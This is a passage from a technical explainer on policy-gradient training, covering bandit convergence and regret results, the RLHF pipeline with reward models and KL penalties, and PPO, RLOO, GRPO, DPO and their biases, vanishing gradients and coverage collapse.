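where K is the number of actions, R is a bound on the size of the rewards, and Δ is the smallest difference between any two mean rewards. The rewards can be noisy, but no two actions may have the same mean. For the three-action bandit this step size is about 0.00005, compared with 2/5 for exact gradients.

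*Small steps no more* (2025) removed the limit and proved the same result for any constant step size. The proof looks at which actions the system samples infinitely often:

1. If the system samples an action only finitely often, the action's probabilities have a finite sum. This limits the total change in its logit, so the logit stays bounded.
2. Suppose the system samples just one action infinitely often. All the other logits are bounded by step 1. The remaining logit changes in proportion to the total probability of the other actions, which also has a finite sum, so it is bounded too. But bounded logits keep every probability above some positive minimum, and the system would then sample every action infinitely often. So it must sample at least two actions infinitely often.
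3. Suppose the best action isn't one of them. Among the actions that the system does sample infinitely often, the worst eventually earns less than J, so its logit can't grow without limit. The best action's logit is bounded by step 1, which means that its probability can't become negligible next to that of the worst one. The system would then sample the best action infinitely often too, which is a contradiction.

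Once the best action keeps getting sampled, it drives out the others one at a time, starting with the worst.

### What "almost surely, eventually" leaves out

The theorem in *Small steps no more* puts no limit on how long convergence takes. The paper's experiments used four actions with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and ten runs of a million updates for each step size. Every run converged with step sizes of 1 and 10. One run was still far from the best action at the end with a step size of 100, and three were with a step size of 1,000. Among the runs that did converge, those with larger steps got closer to the best action.

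In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the better action's probability falls roughly as 1/(αt) during an unbroken series of inferior choices, so the chance that the series lasts longer than T updates falls as T^(−1/α). That is 1/T² with a step size of 0.5 and 1/√T with a step size of 2. With the larger step size, about 1.7% of runs still haven't tried the better action after 1,000 updates, and about 0.05% haven't after a million. Every run eventually tries it, but the average wait at this step size is infinite.

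In bandit research, regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. A good algorithm's regret over n rounds grows only as log n. With a step size of 2 in the example, the expected number of rounds before REINFORCE first chooses the better action grows as √n, so its regret grows at least that fast.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues show that, with their small step size, the expected shortfall after t updates is at most C/t, which adds up to a regret of at most about C log n over n updates. But C is inversely proportional to the average of c², where c is the best action's lowest probability during the run, so an unlucky start can make C very large. They confirmed this in simulations with ten actions. The best action started with a probability of 2% or 3%, and the policy spent a long time on a plateau.

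Using the average past reward as a baseline made those runs worse. The average was close to the dominant action's reward, so on the rare occasions when the best action was sampled, its reward was only slightly above the average and its logit barely rose. A baseline that keeps a policy from settling on a bad action can therefore slow the recovery of a policy that already favors one.

### How small the step has to be

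Researchers have more recently studied which step sizes keep regret low over n rounds. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, summarises findings by Baudry and colleagues (2025). With two actions, regret grows as log n if the step size is no larger than the gap between their mean rewards, but it can grow faster with larger steps. With k actions, the step size also has to shrink as 1/k. If every worse action has a mean reward Δ below the best, a step size of about Δ/k gives regret of order (k² log n)/Δ.

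*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) also describes a lower bound on regret from Baudry and colleagues. For any fixed step size above 3 log 3/(k − 1), which is 0.033 for 100 actions, there is a bandit with a gap of at least 1/2 on which regret eventually grows at least as fast as n^(2/3). Baudry and colleagues also found a small flaw in Mei, Zhong and colleagues' proof of logarithmic regret. Lattimore expects the repaired proof to bound regret by a power of log n.

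Unequal gaps make the problem harder. Lattimore's diffusion analysis replaces the separate updates with a continuous random motion that has the same average and variance. In the hardest case, the best action earns 1, a close rival earns 1 − Δ, and many others earn 0. At first the two good actions are almost impossible to tell apart, and both gain probability as the bad ones lose it. Each logit's gain is proportional to its action's probability, so whichever good action gets ahead by luck also grows faster. By the time the bad actions' probabilities are negligible, one of the two good actions has nearly all the probability, and it may well be the rival.

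With exact gradients and a uniform start, REINFORCE can't settle on the wrong action, because the best action is the most probable from the first update. With sampling noise, a small enough step size lets the difference in reward between the best action and its rival, Δ, outweigh the noise. Lattimore proves that if the step size is above some multiple of Δ², the expected regret over n rounds is proportional to nΔ, as if the system chose the rival in a fixed share of all rounds. The number of actions must be at least proportional to log(n/Δ), so for any particular bandit the result covers a long but finite period. In simulations with ordinary separate updates and Δ = 0.002, the same behaviour appeared with many actions but not with three.

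The Lyapunov analysis covers ordinary updates and gives a guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Δ is the smallest gap, D is the largest gap, and

α ≤ Δ² / (120 D log(nk))

then regret is at most of order k log k log n/α. Several actions may tie for best. Halving both gaps halves the permitted step size and doubles the bound on regret, but halving only the smallest gap changes each by a factor of four.

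For the three-action bandit and a million rounds, the largest permitted step size is about 0.000006. Ignoring the unspecified constant, the bound on regret is then about 7 million, but even choosing the worst action every time would give a regret of only 0.9 million. The guarantee is therefore not useful for this bandit until the number of rounds is much larger. Lattimore suggests that the step size could grow during training, since the danger is greatest at the start, but the right schedule depends on the unknown gaps.

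### More than one state

Most of these theorems apply only to bandits in which every action has its own logit. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* extends its result to tabular policies with many states, but assumes that the exact value of each sampled action is known and that training can start in any state.

For longer tasks, Chung and colleagues offer experimental evidence. They trained a tabular policy to cross a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. They used sampled natural gradients with exact action values and averaged the results over 50 runs for each baseline. With a baseline 1 below b*, the policy got stuck and reached no goal within the time limit. Policies trained with higher baselines earned more, but were too random to earn the best possible return.

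When actions share parameters, the policy can settle on the wrong action even without noise, as in the two-word task. With noise, two runs that start from the same parameters near that task's saddle point can end at different word pairs, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.5.

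## Why are language models trained on human feedback with policy gradients?

Policy gradients can train a language model with billions of parameters despite noise, plateaus and local optima. REINFORCE needs only the log-probability of each sampled action and a score for it. A language model can compute the probability of any text it writes, and human judgement can provide the score. Training also starts from a model that already writes sensible text, so good responses usually turn up among the samples.

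### From comparisons to a reward

People struggle to grade behaviour on a consistent numerical scale, but they can often tell which of two examples is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games and said which clip was better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their answers, and its output became the reward. This made human feedback practical, because people judged less than 1% of the system's behaviour. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The reward model kept changing as new comparisons came in, so the researchers wanted an algorithm that could cope with this and chose policy gradient methods.

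The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It follows the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, in which

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training the reward model adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect the prediction, so their zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting a baseline in the policy update cancels any constant added to all the scores.

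*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. People chose the best of four continuations of a passage, for example the most cheerful one. About 5,000 such choices were enough for the trained model to beat the original in at least 86% of human comparisons. The policy trained on 2 million sampled continuations, about 400 for every human choice.

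Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended this to general instructions. Their pipeline for turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT has three steps:

1. Labellers write good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers rank several responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings. This used 33,000 prompts.
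3. The model from step 1 writes responses to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a policy gradient method updates the language model.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3. Imitation in step 1 accounted for part of the gain, and reinforcement learning improved the ratings further.

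### Why the score function suits text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens at each step, so there are about 10^113 possible continuations of 24 tokens, the length Ziegler and colleagues used. That is too many to sum over, but it is easy to sample a few.

The reward model is a neural network, but its derivatives can't pass straight back to the language model because the text between them is made of discrete tokens. REINFORCE works without those derivatives. It adds up the score functions of the tokens, which software can compute exactly, and multiplies the sum by the reward for the whole response, so nobody has to rate each token. The same update works whether the reward comes from a person's rating, a reward model, or a program that checks a maths answer or runs tests on code.

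### The KL penalty

If the policy maximises only the reward model's score, its text tends to become incoherent. Most pipelines therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference model ρ, usually the model from which reinforcement learning starts. The objective is

J_β(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β E[log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))]

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid, and it preserves coherence in tasks where people judge only style.

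The objective is the average of a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

Unlike the rewards in earlier derivations, R depends on θ. For a single prompt, the product rule therefore gives two terms:

∇E[R] = E[R ∇log π(y|x)] + E[∇R]

The only part of R that contains θ is −β log π(y|x), so ∇R is −β times the score. The score averages to zero, so the second term vanishes and

∇J_β = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)]

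The system can therefore compute R for each sampled response, treat it as a fixed number and use REINFORCE as before. With β = 0.1, a tenfold increase in a response's probability relative to the reference lowers its reward by 0.23, and a tenfold decrease raises it by 0.23.

### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Define

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

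where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/ρ) + β log Z. Substituting this into R cancels the reference model and leaves, for each prompt,

J_β = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so π* is the unique best policy.

For example, take the three-action bandit with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and let its starting probabilities be the reference.

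| Policy | First action | Second action | Third action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Best at β = 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Best at β = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Best at β = 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.0002 | 0.96 |

The reference favours the second action over the first, so the second stays the most probable until β falls below about 0.25. If the reference were uniform, the formula would match the one for entropy regularisation, with β in place of τ.

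*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the solution as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior belief about what text to write, exp(r/β) is the evidence that a response is good, and π* is the updated belief. The penalty makes the target a spread of responses, whereas the best policy without it would give all its probability to the highest-scoring response. Training can still make good responses rare before the policy reaches that target.

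Ziegler and colleagues tested how close training comes to π*, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. They estimated the best possible reward by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training samples, the policy's reward was still well below the optimum for the same divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, reweighting would have needed more samples than they could practically draw.

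### PPO's weights and clipping

Generating text is slow, so it is tempting to use each batch for several updates. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, does so with the probability ratio mentioned earlier,

w = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

and maximises the average of wA, where A is the estimated advantage. At the start w is 1 and its gradient is the score, so the first update is an ordinary policy gradient step. Later updates could push w very far on the evidence of a few samples. PPO therefore replaces wA with

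min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" moves w to the nearest end of the range if it lies outside. The table shows the effect on a token whose old probability was 0.10, with ε = 0.2.

| Advantage | Probability now | w | Effect of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | Pushes the probability up |
| +1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | None |
| +1 | 0.07 | 0.7 | Pushes the probability up |
| −1 | 0.07 | 0.7 | None |
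| −1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | Pushes the probability down |

A sample thus loses its influence once the policy has moved far enough in the direction the sample pushes it, but it can still correct a move the other way. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any limit. The best version that replaced clipping with a KL penalty on each update scored 0.74.

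Ouyang et al. and Ziegler et al. both used PPO, and it became the standard choice. But PPO also trains a critic, so a training run may have to hold four large models in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic.

### Back to REINFORCE

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* (2024) that PPO solves problems that language models mostly don't have. A robot controller starts from random parameters, so its gradient estimates are noisy and a bad update can ruin it. A pretrained language model already puts nearly all its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore expected its gradient estimates to be much less noisy, with no need to accept a biased critic to reduce the noise.

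Their experiments with PPO supported this. The reward was highest when the critic served only as a baseline, and it fell steadily as they relied on the critic more. Clipping affected less than 5% of each batch on average, and removing it slightly improved the results.

They then dropped the critic and treated the whole response as one action. Their preferred method, leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO), samples several responses to each prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others, so it doesn't depend on that response's own reward and causes no bias.

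The comparison also included two alternatives to reinforcement learning. RAFT trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled responses, and DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from human comparisons without a reward model. GPT-4 judged the responses in place of humans, and the table gives the percentage of prompts on which it preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

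| Method | Summaries, Pythia model | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 4 responses | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The result is good evidence that simple estimators work, but weaker evidence that PPO is worse. In the Llama dialogue test, the PPO model's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so the PPO run may have gone wrong. In more recent comparisons, PPO performed about as well as the other methods.

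### GRPO with one correct response in four

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. GRPO keeps PPO's weights and clipping but replaces the critic with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model answers a maths question four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. For all three estimators below, the average update over the group is the score of the correct response minus the average score of the wrong ones, times a positive multiplier that depends on the estimator.

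| Estimator | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +1.00 | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| Group mean only | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.19 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |

If a single logit controlled the chance of a correct answer, one update with a learning rate of 1 would raise that chance from 25% to 30%, 29% and 34%, respectively.

When rewards are 0 or 1, GRPO's multiplier equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* for any group of G responses of which k are correct. The multiplier is √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest when half the responses are correct.

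Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so rewarding a correct answer also reinforces any unnecessary steps in it. But if all four responses open with the same sentence, that sentence's contributions to the update cancel, because the four advantages add up to zero. The update then reinforces or discourages only the tokens after the responses diverge.

A group of answers that are all correct or all incorrect produces no update. If each answer has a 25% chance of being correct, this happens to 32% of groups of four. On a set of 215,608 maths problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. A variant called DAPO discards such groups and samples others.

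### Which changes bias the gradient

Subtracting the group mean is almost harmless. The mean includes each response's own reward, but this only multiplies the leave-one-out advantages by (G − 1)/G, which a slightly larger learning rate offsets. Four other common practices do change the average update.

**Dividing by the standard deviation.** For a single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards, this changes only the length of the average update. The direction can change when different prompts share parameters, because the division gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always or almost never solves. If p is the chance of success on a prompt, the weight in large groups is

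1/√(p(1 − p))

This weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05. Suppose a change in the parameters would raise success on a medium question, with p = 0.5, by 3 percentage points and lower it on a hard one, with p = 0.05, by 2. Average accuracy would rise, but the weighted total would fall, because the gain of 3 × 2 = 6 is smaller than the loss of 2 × 4.6 = 9.2. In effect, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p.

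The effect is weaker in small groups, because hard questions often get no correct answers and so produce no update. Bay and Yearick's figures imply weights of about 1.9 and 2.5 in groups of eight. With those weights, the change above would be a small improvement. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

The original GRPO divides each response's summed token terms by the response's length before averaging over responses, as does the objective in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is then penalised a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. The update therefore favours long wrong answers over short wrong ones, and short correct answers over long correct ones. If responses share an opening but differ in length, their updates to the opening's tokens also no longer cancel.

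Many programs now divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead. *PrAg-PO* (2026) lists TRL, verl and slime among the libraries that do so. This weights all tokens in a group equally, but the total still depends on which responses the model sampled, so a slight bias remains. Dividing by a fixed constant would remove it.

Clipping has no effect on the first update from a fresh batch, when every weight is 1. *DeepSeekMath* reports a single update per batch, so clipping should have done almost nothing there. With repeated updates, clipping allows rare tokens the smallest absolute increases in probability. At ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before its sample stops contributing to the gradient, while a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit from 20% to 28% but keeps the lower one at 20%. GSPO clips whole responses instead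 of single tokens, using the geometric mean of the token weights.

Large training systems often use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. Even with identical parameters, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to a token because they round differently, so the responses come from a slightly different policy than the one used to compute the gradient. If the ratio of the two probabilities were 1.001 at every token, the ratio for a whole response of 1,000 tokens would be about 2.7. Real errors partly cancel, but they can accumulate more over longer responses.

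Rounding can also distort PPO's weights. A common 16-bit number format, bfloat16, rounds a log-probability near −10 to the nearest 1/16. If small errors push two equal probabilities to opposite sides of a rounding boundary, they can appear to differ by about 6%. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the computed weight too large on average, because after exponentiation an upward error in the logarithm raises the weight more than an equal downward error lowers it.

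The weights then reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which is the opposite of what DAPO's limits are meant to achieve. Keeping the model's outputs in full precision fixes this. With numerical fixes alone, Petrenko and colleagues reached 79% on the standard test of AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use apps. This was the best result at the time.

### What DPO and best-of-N give up

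DPO starts from the exact solution of the penalised objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z, which nobody can compute, cancels. The policy can then take the place of π* and learn directly from human comparisons. If y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one, DPO minimises

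−log σ(β log(π(y₊|x)/ρ(y₊|x)) − β log(π(y₋|x)/ρ(y₋|x))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is an ordinary supervised loss with a known derivative. It needs no reward model, no critic and no sampling during training.

DPO, however, gets no feedback on what the current policy writes. It compares responses collected earlier, which become less typical of the policy's output as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* tested whether fresh samples help, using a simpler method that trains a model to imitate correct answers. Training on answers from the starting model and from the current model worked about equally well at first, but the current model's answers gave clearly better results later. GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely, did better than either.

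The DPO loss also depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. If training makes the preferred response half as probable as it was under the reference model and the rejected one a twentieth as probable, the loss still falls, even though both have lost probability to responses that nobody compared.

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the model, scores them and returns the best. It does not update the model, so it avoids noisy gradient estimates and failed training runs. If each response has a 25% chance of being correct and correct responses always score higher than incorrect ones, four samples raise the chance of success to 68% and sixteen raise it to 99%.

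The cost is that every reply takes N times as much generation, and the scorer has to run every time. The method also changes the distribution of responses only slowly as N grows. If ties are negligible, its divergence from the original model is

log N − (N − 1)/N

Best-of-N sampling with N = 4 gives a divergence of 0.64 from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues trained their cheerful model to a divergence of 10, and best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples per reply to reach the same divergence. Policy gradient training does that search once and stores the result in the model's parameters.

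RAFT also stores the result by training on the best response, but it doesn't train on the others. In the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues, RLOO with two responses per prompt earned about as much reward as RAFT with four, and sometimes more. RAFT's reward also fell more than RLOO's when the researchers added noise to the scores, because noise can change which response scores highest.

### Which variants researchers use in 2026

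Research on training language models to reason now mostly uses GRPO and related methods, with automatic checks instead of human comparisons. Bay and Yearick call GRPO the "workhorse" of this kind of training, and Petrenko and colleagues say the leave-one-out estimator is among the most popular for language models.

Many researchers no longer use GRPO in its original form. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, uses DAPO's wider upper limit, filter for unanimous groups and division by the group's total length. It also drops the KL penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* leaves the penalty out too. The penalty was partly meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, but that reason doesn't apply when a program checks the answers.

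The choice of estimator seems to matter less than one might expect from the number of variants. Tan, Wang and colleagues used six algorithms to train two Qwen3 models on 7,500 maths problems in *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026). The table shows the average accuracy on six benchmarks, in per cent.

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| PPO | 56.2 | 57.3 |
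| RLOO | 55.1 | 56.6 |
| GRPO | 55.8 | 57.0 |
| Dr. GRPO | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| DAPO (wider upper limit only) | 55.8 | 56.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | 49.6 | 54.0 |

Apart from REINFORCE++, another critic-free variant, all the methods score within two points of each other. Dr. GRPO is the best of the six on the smaller model but fifth on the larger one, so the small differences may be due to chance. Both are small open models trained on mathematics, and companies may use other methods for their largest models or for human feedback.

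Hu and colleagues at Alibaba find that none of the common critic-free methods keeps its convergence guarantee when agents act over many turns. They propose updating the last turn first and working backwards, so that each turn adapts to later turns that have already improved. On two agent benchmarks, their method scored 24% to 55% higher, in relative terms, than the existing algorithms.

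## What do the limits mean for training language models?

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses the model already produces. With right-or-wrong rewards, there is no update when every response in a group is wrong. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, 98% of groups of 16 responses contain no correct one. A baseline from other prompts would make the wrong answers less likely, but it wouldn't teach the model what to write instead. How much there is to learn from therefore depends on the starting model, and training can also make good responses rarer.

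### Prompts with almost no gradient

Drawing more samples doesn't fully solve the problem, because the exact gradient can be tiny too. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved this for any reward, not only right-or-wrong ones. For a given prompt, let V be the expected reward, σ the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses, and L the length of a response in tokens. Let M be the largest effect that a small change in the parameters can have on the logits. Then, for rewards between −1 and 1,

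|∇V| ≤ 6 L M σ^(2/3)

A tighter bound follows from facts about the score function. With V as the baseline, the gradient is the average of (r − V) times the score. The length of that average is at most σ times the root-mean-square length of the score. Scores of different tokens are uncorrelated and each has a root-mean-square length of at most M, so

|∇V| ≤ σ M √L

V itself doesn't appear on the right side. If every response the model is likely to write to a prompt gets a reward of 0.3, the prompt's gradient is close to zero, even if an unlikely response would get 1. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam don't help much, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, so the prompt's contribution stays negligible.

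Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no variation around it. One of the three was NarrativeQA, where the model should answer a question about a passage. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so all its likely responses were about equally bad.

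Noisy gradient estimates could also have explained the poor results on these prompts, so the researchers ran classification tasks with few enough possible answers to compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still made little progress on inputs whose reward hardly varied, while models learned them quickly through supervised training on the right answers. In a simplified linear model, the researchers proved that reinforcement learning takes time at least proportional to 1/σ², while supervised training takes time at most proportional to log(1/σ). Ignoring constants, these bounds are 10,000 and about 5 when σ = 0.01.

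On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or the entropy bonus lowered this to between 0.01 and 0.08. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.54. A supervised phase with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled examples still led to 96% of the final reward achieved with the full phase. These were small, older models, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

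### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A learned reward model also determines how much the reward varies. Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that accuracy alone isn't enough to make a reward model effective for training.

Suppose a language model's usual responses score 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, while text it almost never writes gets scores from −1 to 1. The ranking may be perfect, but the scores barely differ among the responses that training will sample. Rescaling the rewards can't fix this, since the scores already use the whole range.

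The time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold smaller variance thus makes this minimum time ten times as long. To prove the minimum, Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient. A small initial gradient alone wouldn't be enough, because the gradient might grow quickly once training began.

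For tabular policies, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly can raise it quickly. This fast improvement happens when the inaccurate model gives one truly good response a much higher score than everything else. The best reward model also depends on the language model, because a high score for a response is useless if the language model never writes that response.

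Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, with leave-one-out REINFORCE. A strong existing reward model played the part of the true human preferences. The researchers trained five reward models to predict its rankings and built a sixth that kept the rankings but squeezed the scores together. After putting all rewards on the same scale, they measured these variances on the starting policy's responses:

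| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Five learned reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| Same rankings, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. Six models are few, and one was flat by design, so these correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

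In tests with four public reward models and several language models, the best reward model differed from one language model to the next. The reward model whose scores had the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise accordingly.

### How training can lose good responses

These results concern prompts where the signal is weak from the start. Huang and colleagues proved that REINFORCE can also start with a strong signal and lose it. They measure a policy's coverage by

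C = E[1/π(best responses | prompt)]

where the average is over prompts. For each prompt, 1/π is the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, so a small C means good coverage. Hard prompts dominate the average. If 99 prompts in 100 have a success rate of one half and the last has one in a thousand, C is about 12.

Coverage determines how well best-of-N sampling works, since about C/ε samples per prompt are enough to find a best response with probability 1 − ε. One would hope that training from a base model with good coverage is similarly cheap. Huang and colleagues construct a bandit in which it isn't:

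| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε others | 0 | 1/2 in total |

C starts at 6, so 26 samples from the base model are enough to find the best response 99% of the time. REINFORCE starts from the same base model, with a separate logit for each response, and uses exact gradients. During the first phase, expected reward rises at every step, but the best response becomes exponentially rare. The researchers call this coverage collapse.

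The mechanism resembles the self-trapping in small bandits, but here the best response is common at first. Each zero-reward response is so rare that its logit barely changes. The total probability of these responses falls mainly because the runner-up's logit rises, which also lowers the best response's probability. Expected reward still increases because so much probability moves from the zero-reward responses to the runner-up. Later, the best response recovers slowly from a tiny probability.

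The theorem covers any learning rate α up to 1/5 and any strength of KL penalty towards the base model, including none. To get within ε of the best reward and stay there, REINFORCE needs at least

e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α √ε) updates

Without a KL penalty, a stronger lower bound holds. At α = 1/5 the two bounds give:

| ε | Runner-up's reward | Minimum updates, any KL penalty | Minimum updates, no KL penalty |
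|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 680 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | 57 billion | about 10^270 |

Each row is a different task, because ε also sets the runner-up's reward and the number of worthless responses. A policy stuck on the runner-up falls only 3ε short of the best reward, so in the last row the astronomical wait brings an improvement of about 0.0002. At an accuracy of 1%, the theorem implies almost nothing.

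A second example shows a more noticeable loss. Huang and colleagues gave the best response a reward of 1, the runner-up 0.8, and a hundred others 0. The best response started with a probability of 1/16 and the runner-up with 1/3. With exact gradients and a weak KL penalty towards the base model, expected reward stayed on a long plateau and first reached 0.99 after 7,364 updates. This delay is far from exponential, and the experiment did not involve a language model.

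### Why resetting the reference helps

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near the base model, but a penalty strong enough to do so also stops the policy from becoming nearly optimal. In the first bandit, the penalty's weight β can be at most about 2.2ε if the policy is to end within ε of the best reward. In the second, Huang and colleagues set β to 0.042. A response that has become ten times rarer than in the base model then gets a bonus of only 0.10, and the slope of that bonus is proportional to the response's reduced probability. The penalty therefore becomes strong too late to prevent the collapse.

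Their remedy is to keep the penalty strong but to move the reference. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy becomes the new reference, and the algorithm then maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence from it. An exact solution of every round would give, after t rounds,

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) exp(t r(x, y)/β)

Ten rounds at β = 1 thus lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, but in smaller steps. In each exact round, the best response's probability can only rise, because no other response's probability is multiplied by a larger factor. After t rounds, the remaining gap in reward is at most β log C / t, where C is the base model's coverage.

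Real training solves each round only approximately, and the errors could build up. Huang and colleagues prove that they don't if each round ends close enough to its exact solution. The gap is then at most β log(2C)/T after T rounds, and for most prompts the best responses stay at least half as likely as under the base model. With C = 6 and 100 rounds, the guarantee about best responses covers at least 79% of prompts, but each round must end very close to its exact solution, with a divergence of at most about 5 × 10^(−8).

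For a simplified PPO with resets and no clipping, they go further and bound the whole cost. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of gradient steps is at most proportional to

C B³ / ε³

where B limits the size of the features and of the reward's weights on them. Halving ε multiplies this by 8, whereas the earlier bound grows exponentially. The strong penalty makes the difference by keeping each new policy close to its reference, where a small gradient does imply a nearly optimal policy for that round.

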